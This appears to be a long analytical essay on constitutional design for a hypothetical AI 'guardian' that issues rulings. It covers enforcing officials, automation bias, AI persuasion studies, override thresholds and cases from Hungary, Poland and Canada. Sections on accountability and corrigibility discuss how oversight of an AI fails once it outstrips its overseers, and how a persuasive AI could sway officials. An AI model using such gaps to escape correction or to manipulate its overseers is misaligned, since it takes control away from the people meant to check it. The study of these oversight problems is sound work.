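The figures hold only if the officials decide independently. If one president appoints all three and can dismiss them, they may all make the same decision on each ruling. Every rule in the table then gives the same result as a single official, 70 percent for correct rulings and 20 percent for mistaken ones. In practice the result for correct rulings would probably be worse, since those are the rulings the president would want to stop, and the president could threaten everyone able to carry them out.

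Suppose that three officials can carry out rulings, and that an official under the president's control carries out a correct ruling against the president with probability 0.1. If the president controls all three and they act as one, the ruling succeeds 10 percent of the time, no matter how many of them must act. If the president controls only one, and the other two each act with probability 0.7, independently of one another, the ruling succeeds 91.9 percent of the time when any one official is enough, 53.2 percent when two must act, and 4.9 percent when all three must. Requiring all three to act therefore gives the president an effective veto through control of a single official.

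### Making officials independent

The most direct remedy is to have different bodies appoint the officials. The legislature might choose one, the judges another and regional governments a third. But the president's party has a majority in the legislature, so it could fill that post alone unless the constitution required more than a simple majority. The Venice Commission recommended requiring a qualified majority to choose the judges of Poland's Tribunal. A two-thirds requirement would force the president's party to win votes from other parties. It would also let either side block an appointment, so the constitution should keep the previous official in place until there is a successor.

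Officials also need protection from dismissal, but that protection is only as strong as the law that provides it. Hallam (2025, *Hungary passes bill reinforcing president's post*) reported that in December 2025 Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, passed a law that made it harder to unseat President Sulyok. Fidesz lost the election the following April, and the winning party took 141 of the 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution. The amendment Sulyok signed in July included an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended four judges' terms on 1 September, according to Wahl (2026, *Hungary*).

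The new government presented these removals as repairing captured institutions. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) argued that the plans to remove the president and the head of the court lacked due process safeguards. Either way, a governing party with two-thirds of the seats could remove the officials who carry out a guardian's rulings in the same way. The president in the running example falls short of two-thirds, so the constitution would protect these officials from removal, but an ordinary law might protect them only until the next vote.

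Personal liability would give officials a reason to resist pressure. A treasury chief threatened by the president, for example, would have to weigh those threats against the risk of prosecution for funding an unlawful operation. Officials who obey a ruling in good faith would need immunity in case it later turns out to be wrong. But liability for refusing also makes officials more willing to carry out mistaken rulings. If it raised the probability that each official carries out a correct ruling from 0.7 to 0.9, and a mistaken one from 0.2 to 0.5, the two-of-three rule would carry out 97.2 percent of correct rulings and half of the mistaken ones. Liability could also strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is probably better to punish officials who refuse a clear duty or give no reasons, but not those who honestly disagree about a discretionary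 act.

A substitute should take over automatically, without an appointment. Under Hungary's statute, if the court's president and vice-president are both unable to attend, the full court can decide cases only if a judge chosen by the president is there. Hungary's July draft would give this role to the oldest judge, so that the court could still work if the president had not chosen anyone. Even when it is clear who the substitute is, people can dispute whether the substitute's turn has come, as Poland's two sides did over the Tribunal's longest-serving judge. A guardian's designer should therefore state that refusal counts as inability, and that silence counts as refusal after a fixed number of days.

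Such a deadline would also have helped Poland's human rights commissioner, who received no legal basis for the refusal because no official had formally refused. Officials who decline to carry out a ruling should have to publish signed reasons. In the wartime example, the head of the electoral commission could write that the guardian had misread the clause on wartime delays, and lawyers could check the clause the same day. An official who refused only out of fear of the president would have to invent a legal argument and defend it in public. Some would do this, as the Polish government did with its claims about procedure, so a court must still be able to reject bad reasons.

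### The objection that nobody elected them

Under these protections, voters don't choose the officials and an elected president can't remove them. Critics could fairly say that this repeats the problem with the guardian, which is also unelected. If two of these officials carry out a mistaken ruling, they block a policy that voters supported.

Defenders can reply that the officials have very little power of their own. They can't propose a policy or start a case, and can act only on a ruling the guardian has already issued. Elected bodies appoint at least some of them, for limited terms. The alternative is to let the president's subordinates decide whether a ruling against the president takes effect, which is roughly what happened in Poland. South Korea's commanders were also unelected, and by holding back they let the Assembly overrule the president, both of whom were elected.

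The reply is strong when an official refuses to help a president stay in office without an election. It is weaker when voters and the guardian disagree about an ordinary law, because the officials are then helping a machine overrule an elected majority. In those cases an elected body needs a way to set the ruling aside. But if a simple majority were enough, a president's party that held one could reject every ruling the officials were willing to carry out.

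## Keeping officials from approving every ruling by habit

Protecting officials from the president makes it safer for them to carry out a correct ruling, but it doesn't help them notice a mistaken one. If they sign whatever the guardian sends them, its rulings are self-executing in practice. This is a problem only when officials have discretion, since an editor whose only duty is to publish rulings is supposed to sign them without review.

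The three officials in the earlier example each carried out 70 percent of correct rulings and 20 percent of mistaken ones, and two of the three had to act. Suppose each now approves half of all rulings unread and judges the other half as before. One official's chance of acting on a mistaken ruling rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6,

and the chance of acting on a correct one rises to 0.85. Under the two-of-three rule, 93.9 percent of correct rulings and 64.8 percent of mistaken ones then take effect. If only 28 of the guardian's 100 rulings against the government are right, the officials carry out about 26 correct rulings and 47 mistaken ones. Just 36 percent of the rulings that take effect are right, compared with three-quarters when the officials read everything.

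### Why officials stop checking

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow a system without checking easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. A police commander who carries out the guardian's ruling without opening the constitution shows the weak form. One who has read the emergency clause, thinks it covers the president's decree, and still defers to the guardian shows the strong form. More time might help the first commander, but the second needs a reason to trust their own reading.

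Heavy workloads can turn review into a formality even without AI. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, a win without a trial. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment. In one sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects this serious. The research assistants who did the audit needed 14 minutes per case, compared with the staff's four.

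Fear of blame also discourages officials from refusing. Let *q* be the probability, in an official's opinion, that a ruling is mistaken. Let *K* be the personal cost of refusing a correct ruling and *L* the personal cost of carrying out a mistaken one. Refusing is the safer choice for the official only if *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *K*, which means when

*q* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If the penalty for carrying out a wrong ruling equals the penalty for refusing a correct one, an official will refuse any ruling they think is probably wrong. If the penalty for refusing a correct ruling is nine times as large, the official will refuse only when more than 90 percent sure that the ruling is wrong. Immunity for officials who obey in good faith makes them even less likely to refuse, because it reduces the penalty for carrying out a wrong ruling, but they need that immunity to stand up to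 the president.

Officials may also lack the skill to check rulings. Governments usually adopt an automated system because it outperforms people, then ask the same people to catch its mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Skills also fade when a machine does most of the work. An official who has approved 200 correct rulings about filing deadlines has had no practice interpreting emergency powers, which an election ruling may require.

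### How often people defer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known critique of human oversight, though it predates today's AI models. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies asked. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

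Green also argued that these policies make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame to frontline staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Following an algorithm's output can therefore be risky for officials too.

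But people don't defer to machines uniformly. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They found no evidence of automation bias in either of two studies. In the second, however, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

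Selective adherence may be a bigger danger for a guardian than blind trust. An official who supports the president could approve every ruling against opposition mayors within the hour, then spend three weeks studying the one about the postponed election, and their overall approval rate would still look normal.

Judges often override tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions, according to a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who changed their decisions in response to such a tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. Green had read the evidence on overrides as mostly bad, because many judges used them to detain people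 who would have been released under the tool's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think there is too little evidence to say when overrides help.

Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas that produce a score. A guardian would give reasons in fluent prose, which makes advice more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The research on judges may therefore understate how much officials would defer to a guardian.

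The closest recent experiment is the second part of the Los Angeles project. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students to review default judgments, then gave each student 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case. Half worked alone. The others had an AI assistant that recommended a finding on whether each of seven legal requirements was met and cited passages from the file. The assisted students were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and took 25.9 percent less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that unaided students had judged correctly.

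For a guardian, it matters more whether human review improves on the AI's own answers. The assisted students were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The students also had more time than the court's staff and faced no threat of dismissal, so the result is only mildly encouraging.

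### How advice gains force

In early 2026 the Czech Constitutional Court added an AI chatbot to its website to answer questions about its case law. Each answer carries a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice or a binding interpretation. Ondřej Kadlec argues in *Giving Answers, Raising Questions* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the disclaimer probably won't stop people from relying on the answers, because they appear on the court's own site and are presented as based on its decisions.

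Kadlec's main example concerns a president's powers. The Czech constitution says that the president dissolves the lower house if three-fifths of its members vote for dissolution. The chatbot said that the president has no discretion to refuse. Most constitutional scholars seem to agree, but in 2021 the president argued that he had some discretion, and the court has never ruled on this. The chatbot's answer would give a citizen the impression that the matter was settled. Kadlec relies on general research about advisory tools and doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on its users. Still, a guardian's declaration about an untested emergency clause could easily mislead officials in the same way.

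A guardian that could also talk to officials would have much more influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had been paid to research the issues. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised over three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers.

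AI's advantage seems to come from producing more text in less time. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants also mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but an official may have to decide on a ruling the same afternoon.

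The participants were discussing policy, not checking a legal ruling, and an official who can consult the constitution may be harder to persuade. A designer should still keep rulings short and prevent the guardian from chatting with the officials who decide whether to carry them out. The same limits should apply to the government's reply. Otherwise the president could use a persuasive AI to convince the police commander that the guardian had misread the emergency clause.

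### Accountability when the AI knows more than its overseers

If officials can't check the guardian, another body may still be able to hold it accountable. The political scientist Mark Bovens divides accountability into three parts. Transparency means others can see what an institution does and why. Answerability means the institution must justify its decisions to a body that can question it. Sanctionability means it faces consequences for poor performance.

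Rost uses central banks to show how the parts can support each other. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one when the term ends. Rost argues that this stops working if an AI is far more capable than its overseers. Legislators could still publish the AI's reasoning, question it and threaten to replace it, but they could not follow the reasoning, judge the answers or tell when to replace it. All three parts fail together because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI independently.

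This claim belongs to a wider framework for what Rost calls bounded superintelligent authority. To qualify, an arrangement must meet five conditions:

1. An AI far more capable than any human institution has a defined role in government.
2. The constitution limits it to a specified area.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep all other powers.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
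5. The arrangement ends unless people periodically renew it.

Rost assumes the AI at least tries to do its job, then assesses the arrangement on six dimensions. The arrangement fails on four of them because of the gap in ability itself.

| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can understand and assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
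| Accountability | Overseers can see, question and punish | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | The AI has no uncontrolled power to interfere in people's lives | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | The AI acts only where lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better design might fix |
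| Resilience | Government keeps working if the AI fails | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Legitimacy fails because people could not follow the AI's reasoning even if they saw all of it. Researchers may eventually find ways to reveal hidden reasoning, but better tools would not make it understandable to people. Non-domination fails even if the AI is benevolent, because people would still live at the mercy of something they couldn't effectively challenge. Subsidiarity fails gradually, as the guardian is given more to decide. A legislature that likes its rulings on term limits might ask it to review curfews, and a crisis might then extend its role further. Resilience fails because the whole system depends on one AI, though several AIs that check each other might help.

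A guardian that only issues declarations has little power to dominate anyone directly, because its findings change nobody's legal position, and ministries and courts can carry on if it breaks down. But limiting it to declarations does much less for accountability. A legislature deciding whether to keep the guardian has to know whether its declarations are right, which is just as hard as knowing whether annulments are right.

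A 2016 Wisconsin case shows how hard it is to keep advice separate from decisions. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. Rost thinks this separation can last while judges can still form their own views. Green calls the court's reasoning contradictory, because a score has no purpose if it must not change any sentence, and is more than background information if it does. Declarations are likewise useful only if they influence officials, and once they do, somebody has to be able to tell when they are wrong.

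Rost's claim that the three parts fail together is convincing for questions of judgment, such as how far the emergency power reaches, but too strong for rules that can be checked against a record. However capable the guardian is, a legislator can check the president's start date, ask for a missing source, and demand a new operator if the guardian cites a vote that never took place. Rost's argument is also purely theoretical and concerns an AI far more capable than any human institution, whereas lawyers can still find faults in the reasoning of the systems researchers have tested on legal questions.

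Sanctions need a human target. A legislature can dismiss a central banker, but it can't embarrass or fine software, so it would have to penalise the guardian's developer or operator, for instance by ending the contract after a human court had reversed a set number of rulings.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials record their own view before seeing the ruling | The guardian's answer shapes theirs | Green cites two studies in which similar methods helped |
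| Planted faulty rulings | Nobody knows whether officials are checking | Recommended for training, but no known trial with a guardian |
| A second AI that argues against the ruling | Officials hear only one side | No known trial on constitutional rulings |
| Reasons that a layperson can check | Officials lack legal skill | The trial with 66 law students |
| A limit on caseload | Officials lack time | The Los Angeles audit, but no trial of a limit |

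Recording a view before seeing the ruling takes officials little effort, and the records would show how often they change their minds afterward. But if the guardian publishes its finding within minutes, officials will see it on the news. They would have to receive the decree before the guardian published, and even an hour's delay might matter if troops were already moving. Their notes should also stay sealed until they have acted, so that the president can't identify and threaten the doubters in advance.

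Planted cases would show whether officials notice mistakes, which their approval rate can't. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. For officials, though, frequent agreement may only mean that the guardian is usually right. Suppose an official who reads every ruling catches 80 percent of planted errors, while one who reads a tenth of them catches 8 percent. The chance of approving all five faulty rulings in a test is

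0.2⁵ = 0.03 percent

for the careful official and

0.92⁵ = 66 percent

for the careless one. Five planted cases would therefore be enough to raise serious doubts about an official who approved them all. The tests must stay out of the official gazette, or the public might act on a fake ruling. Officials also need a quick way to confirm that a real ruling is real, because a commander who wanted to ignore it could claim to have thought it was a drill.

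A second AI, ideally from a different developer, could point out a weakness the officials had missed. But if the two AIs argued at length, the officials might choose whichever was more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people judge the accuracy of AI's claims poorly. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people overseeing an AI they knew was usually right, found it hard to give these overseers useful help. The second AI should probably have to identify one specific error, with a source, in a page or less.

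Giving officials reasons they can check has the best direct evidence for preventing habitual approval, although the form of the reasons matters. Green found that explanations of how an algorithm works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. The Los Angeles assistant quoted the passages behind each recommendation, so students could compare the quotation with the original. But the experiment compared this assistant with no assistant, not with one that gave no citations, so it can't show how much the citations helped. The requirements were also mostly factual, so citations may help much less when officials check a ruling on a disputed emergency clause.

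The more the guardian reviews, the less time officials have to check each ruling. In the earlier example, it condemned 68 of 1,000 national decrees and regulations a year, which would give an official with 220 working days about three days for each ruling. If it also reviewed 30,000 local decisions and condemned the same share, it would add 2,040 rulings a year, or about nine per working day. A cap on rulings would protect the officials' time but create a queue. A president could issue dozens of dubious decrees in the same week as the election decree and hope that officials reached the ruling on the election too late. Rulings on elections and terms of office should therefore go to the front of the queue.

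Recorded views and cited evidence are probably the first measures to adopt, along with planted cases to test whether the first two work. None of these would help an official who knows a ruling is wrong but is afraid to refuse it.

### Court rules that keep humans in charge

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* in December 2025. The guidelines leave constitutional review to human judgment, even if AI becomes good at it, because such review affects how citizens "have decided to govern themselves". An AI guardian with binding rulings would contradict this directly, and one limited to declarations would still do the analysis that CEPEJ wants humans to do.

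For other judicial work, the guidelines say that AI output must never bind a judge. Judges should be able to opt out of AI suggestions, developers shouldn't design the systems to be as persuasive as possible, and courts should document any use of AI in decisions. Judges also don't have to explain why they depart from an AI's recommendation, because CEPEJ wants to protect them from pressure to conform. That concern is a fair objection to making officials publish reasons only when they refuse a ruling, since this makes signing much easier than refusing. But without published reasons, an official who refused out of fear of the president could hide that motive. Requiring a short signed reason for approvals as well would reduce the imbalance.

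The Philippine Supreme Court adopted its own framework for AI use in February 2026. *PHL Supreme Court adopts AI rules* (Marzan, 2026) reports that AI may never be the sole basis for a decision and that the court must authorise every AI tool. Judges and staff who use one to prepare court documents must disclose its name and version, what they used it for, and how much human oversight there was. They remain personally responsible for the result. The framework also provides for training on automation bias, regular audits and a permanent committee.

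These rules specify who must decide, but a requirement that the person actually think is much harder to enforce. A judge who spends thirty seconds on an AI draft and signs it can report that a human made the decision. The CEPEJ guidelines are non-binding and set no minimum review time or target for catching errors. The Philippine audits could go further by testing the judges as well as the software.

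Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving an overseer's decision was biased requires knowing the correct decision. In constitutional disputes, people often disagree about what the correct decision is. Planted test cases avoid this problem because they contain a deliberate error, such as a misquoted clause or a vote that never took place, but they can't test officials on questions that have no agreed answer.

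Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to publish evidence that human oversight of it works, and the public should have to review and approve the plan. For a guardian, that evidence could come from a trial in which officials reviewed a mix of sound and faulty rulings under realistic deadlines. If they approved most of the faulty ones, the legislature would have good reason to limit the guardian to declarations or give it no role.

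## Setting the majority that can override a ruling

Careful officials will stop some of the guardian's mistakes, but they are also unelected. An override gives the last word to a human body, usually an elected one, by letting it vote to set a ruling aside. In the running example, the president's party holds 170 of the legislature's 300 seats, so the majority required determines whether the party can set aside rulings against the president without votes from anyone else.

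A designer could leave out the override. The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 considered a council of revision, in which the executive and some judges would have examined every bill before it became law. *The Power of Congress to Make the Supreme Court More Like a Council of Revision* (Harrison, 2026) models a strict version with an absolute veto. Once this council approves a bill, nobody can challenge the law on the constitutional grounds that the council considers. A guardian with the same power could make its mistakes permanent, including mistaken approvals. James Madison's version would have let Congress override the council and enact a law over judges' objections (The Constitutionalist, *July 21*, 2021). The convention rejected the council and gave the president a veto, which a two-thirds vote in each house could override.

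### Counting the votes

The table shows what each threshold would mean for the president's party, if the constitution counts votes against all 300 seats.

| Share required | Votes needed | Extra votes the party needs | As a share of the other 130 members | Members who can block an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 151 | 0 | 0% | 150 |
| Three-fifths | 180 | 10 | 7.7% | 121 |
| Two-thirds | 200 | 30 | 23.1% | 101 |
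| Three-quarters | 225 | 55 | 42.3% | 76 |

If overriding a ruling takes a simple majority, the party can reject every ruling on its own. If it takes three-fifths, the party needs ten more votes, and a president who can offer ministries and direct prosecutors could probably get them. A threshold that required thirty more votes would be much harder to reach quietly.

These figures change if the constitution counts only the members present. The party's 170 votes are two-thirds of 255, so a two-thirds override passes if 45 opponents stay away. A three-fifths override needs only 17 absences. The president could cause these absences by arresting opposition members, and an opposition walkout would have the same effect. Requiring a share of all seats removes this problem, but it makes an override harder in a real emergency, when members may be unable to travel.

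### Councils of revision in New York and Illinois

New York had a council of revision from 1777 to 1821. The governor, the chancellor (head of a separate branch of the courts) and the judges of the state's supreme court reviewed every bill, and two-thirds of each house could pass it over their objections. *The Second Constitution, 1821* (2018), an online copy of a chapter from Charles Lincoln's history of the state's constitution, gives two counts of the vetoes. Jonas Platt, a judge who sat on the council, reported 128 vetoes among 6,590 bills, 83 of them on constitutional grounds. Alfred Street, whose 1859 history of the council covers a slightly longer period, found 169 vetoes, of which the legislature overrode 51, or 30 percent. By another count, the legislature overrode only 17 of the 128 vetoes, or 13 percent. On any of these figures most vetoes held, but legislators could sometimes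 reach two-thirds.

Illinois had a similar council from 1818 to 1848, but a simple majority of each house's full membership could override it. *Illinois Council of Revision*, from the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, reports that the legislature overrode only 11 of 104 vetoes, though the lower threshold should have led to more overrides than in New York. The legislature amended 62 of the bills to meet the council's objections and dropped 30, and the council withdrew one veto. Most of these disputes ended in a better-drafted bill, which suggests that legislators often had no strong reason to fight. The president in the running example does have a strong reason, because no amendment of the decree can both delay the election and respect the term limit.

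In November 1820 New York's legislature voted to call a convention to revise the state constitution. The council vetoed the bill by three votes to two, with Governor DeWitt Clinton breaking the tie, partly because the bill didn't first ask voters whether they wanted a convention. The legislature didn't have the two-thirds majority it needed to override the veto, so it passed a new bill that put the question to voters first. In April 1821 they approved the convention by 109,346 to 34,901, and the convention abolished the council.

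The council lost despite having a good legal argument. Much of the resentment came from its power to veto bills it merely thought unwise, as it did in 45 of Platt's 128 vetoes. Daniel Tompkins, a former governor, complained that it had become "the third branch of the legislature". According to *The Second Constitution, 1821*, some people at the time suggested that the council would have survived if it had kept to constitutional questions. A guardian would decide only those questions, which should make it less unpopular. But a reviewer that a minority can always protect may still gain enough opponents to abolish it.

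### Two-thirds overrides in Poland and Romania

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal began work in 1986, under communist rule. Until the 1997 constitution took effect, the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, could reject its rulings against statutes by a two-thirds vote with at least half of the 460 deputies present. If only 230 deputies attended, 154 votes were enough, about a third of the house. The 1997 constitution made the Tribunal's judgments final, although for two more years the Sejm could reject most rulings on statutes older than the constitution.

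Romania's 1991 constitution let parliament override some Constitutional Court rulings by a vote of two-thirds of all the members of each chamber. If the court objected to a bill before the president had signed it, parliament could pass the same text again by that majority, and the president then had to sign. Parliament couldn't override rulings on laws already in force. A 2003 revision abolished the override.

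A designer could borrow the Romanian limit and allow overrides only for bills. Parliament could then not override a ruling against the president's decree. To postpone the election, the president would have to put the delay into a bill, debate it in public and find 200 votes after the guardian ruled against it. The drawback is that if the guardian made a mistaken ruling on an existing law, parliament could only amend the constitution or wait for the guardian to reverse it.

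### Canada's simple majority

Canada allows an override by an ordinary vote. The notwithstanding clause, section 33 of the 1982 Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare in an Act that the Act will operate despite certain rights, including freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it.

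Because the threshold is so low, the main restraint is political embarrassment, and it has weakened. Governments used the clause only a handful of times between the late 1980s and 2018, according to *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026). Since then Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan have used it for laws on matters such as strikes, health care for transgender youth and the pronouns that schools use for students. Public anger can still make a government back down. In November 2022 Ontario used the clause to ban a strike by education workers, then repealed the law within two weeks after unions threatened wider strikes.

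The clause requires an express declaration, but voters learn little from it. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada held that a legislature need only cite the numbers of the sections it is overriding. Quebec's Bill 21, a 2019 law that bars teachers, police officers and some other public workers from wearing religious symbols, listed every section that the clause can override. A guardian's constitution could require the motion to override to repeat the guardian's finding in plain words. Members would then vote on a sentence such as "The president will stay in office for twelve months after the term has ended," which some of the 170 might find harder to support than a list of numbers.

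Quebec also attached the clause to Bill 21 before any court had ruled on it. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, reads this as an implicit admission that the law breached the Charter. If the president's party could do the same, the president could issue the decree with an override already in place, and officials would never receive a binding ruling to carry out. It's safer to allow an override only after the guardian has published its finding. The government would then have to accept a block until the vote, which is reasonable if the legislature can meet within days.

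Time limits on overrides have a mixed record. In December 1988, days after losing in the Supreme Court, Quebec used Canada's notwithstanding clause to keep outdoor commercial signs in French only. In 1993, as the override neared its five-year limit, Quebec replaced the law with one that allowed other languages. But Quebec has renewed its override for Bill 21 once, and Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026) laments that voters re-elected the government that had used it. A time limit makes legislators decide again and gives voters a chance to replace them first, but it does little for a minority whose rights most voters are content to restrict.

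### What the Bill 21 ruling decided

Canada's Supreme Court ruled on Bill 21 on 27 November 2026. Six of the seven judges held that Quebec had validly used the clause, according to the court's summary, *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that an override needs no earlier court decision and no "substantive justification", according to CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). Legislatures are to decide the merits of using the clause.

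The judges divided more closely on whether a court may still declare that a law breaches the Charter once a legislature has overridden the rights concerned. Four said that it may, while Wagner and two colleagues thought that courts lacked the power. The court issued no such declaration about Bill 21 because only three of the four would have made one. The fourth, Justice Sheilah Martin, saw no need for it because she would have struck the law down on another ground, the Charter's guarantee of equality between men and women.

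It is uncertain whether those four opinions bind later courts. *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* (Hartery, 2026) argues that only one judge, Nicholas Kasirer, had to answer the question, since the other three would have struck the law down anyway. The court will return to the question in March 2027, in a case about Saskatchewan's law on pronouns in schools. Martin has now left the court. Of the nine judges due to hear the case, three have said no, three have said yes and three have not yet given a view, so any two of those three could settle it if they agree.

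According to Mach, Justice Andromache Karakatsanis argued that declarations would help voters by "informing citizens how their representatives have chosen to temporarily override rights". A designer who agrees should state in the constitution that the guardian keeps its right to publish findings after an override. Canada's Charter does not address the question, and its judges still disagree about it after more than forty years.

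### Rules that no vote can set aside

The court did strike down part of Bill 21. All seven judges held that its ban on face coverings in Quebec's legislature, as applied to members, breached section 3 of the Charter, which protects the right to vote and to stand for election. The notwithstanding clause doesn't cover that section, so Quebec's override didn't protect this part of the ban.

The clause doesn't cover section 4 either, which says that no elected legislature may sit for more than five years. The exception is in "real or apprehended war, invasion or insurrection", when a legislature may sit longer unless more than a third of its members vote against the extension. A rule like this would nearly suit the running example. In a genuine war, most of the opposition would probably accept a delay. If the emergency were a pretext, 101 votes would be enough to stop the delay, and 130 members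 are outside the president's party.

The exception has a weakness, because it counts votes against the delay. If the police kept 30 of the 130 away, only 100 could vote no, which is exactly a third, and the extension would stand. Requiring 200 votes in favour would prevent this, but a war that kept more than 100 members away would make even a sensible delay impossible. Letting members vote remotely would reduce both risks, provided that the president doesn't control the network.

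Election dates and term limits can therefore be protected from an ordinary override and still be open to change, if the rule itself states the exception and the majority it requires. The rules on overriding need the same protection, or 170 members could lower the threshold and then use the lower one to override a ruling.

This protected list should be short. If the guardian misreads a rule on it, no override vote can correct the mistake, and the only remedies are a constitutional amendment or a human court that can reverse the guardian. The best candidates for the list are the rules that also suit an evidence gate, such as the length of a term, because mistakes about them should be rare and easy to show.

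### Two-thirds of the seats without two-thirds of the voters

A two-thirds rule protects a ruling only if no single party or alliance can hold two-thirds of the seats. In Hungary, the alliance of Fidesz and its small partner, the Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP), won two-thirds of the seats in four elections in a row.

| Election | Share of the national list vote | Seats won | Share of seats |
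|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2018 | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |

Since 2014, Hungarians have elected 106 of parliament's 199 members in single districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. The opposition was divided in 2014, and the Fidesz alliance took 96 of those districts. Its 133 seats in total were the minimum for a two-thirds majority, so losing one by-election in February 2015 ended its supermajority. The system can also favor a party that defeats Fidesz, as in April 2026, when the winning party took 141 seats, or 70.9 percent.

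A party with enough seats to amend the constitution doesn't need an override. In October 2010 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax of 98 percent on some severance payments to public employees. Within weeks parliament brought back the tax in a revised form and amended the constitution so that the court could no longer review most laws on taxes and the budget. Drafters therefore have to set the override and amendment thresholds together. If an override needs three-quarters and an amendment needs two-thirds, a party with 200 of 300 seats will amend the constitution instead. An override that needs far fewer votes than an amendment gives a majority an easy way around the constitution without changing it.

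These results also weaken the democratic case for a simple majority. At Hungary's 2014 ratio of seats to votes, the invented president's 170 seats would represent only about 38 percent of voters, so an override by those members would not be the people overruling a machine in any strong sense.

An override could require support from at least two parties, but the Fidesz alliance would have formally met that requirement, because KDNP has its own group in the Hungarian parliament although it runs on a joint list with Fidesz. Giving each party a share of the override vote equal to its share of the national vote would be harder to evade. In 2014, the Fidesz alliance would have had 44.9 percent instead of 66.8, and it would not have reached even three-fifths in any of the four elections. This method needs extra rules for independents and for members who change party, and the president's lawyers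 would look for gaps in those rules. A second chamber chosen by a more proportional system is a more familiar way to get some of the same protection.

### What a high threshold costs

If an override requires two-thirds of a 300-member legislature, 101 members can keep any ruling in force. Suppose the guardian wrongly blocks a law that pays for flood repairs, and 199 members vote to override it. The override fails by one vote, and the repairs stop. Some of the 101 may think the guardian is right, while others may want to see the government fail.

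The earlier example of 100 rulings against the government roughly illustrates the trade-off. When two of three careful officials had to act, they carried out about 22 correct rulings and 8 mistaken ones. If a simple majority can override rulings, a governing party that rejects every ruling against it removes all 30. If overriding takes two-thirds, and enough opposition members join in to override half of the mistaken rulings and one in twenty of the correct ones, about 21 correct and 4 mistaken rulings remain. The share that are correct rises from about three-quarters to 84 percent. If the opposition never joins in, all 8 mistakes stay. Nobody has measured how an opposition would behave, and its behaviour probably depends on how close the next election is.

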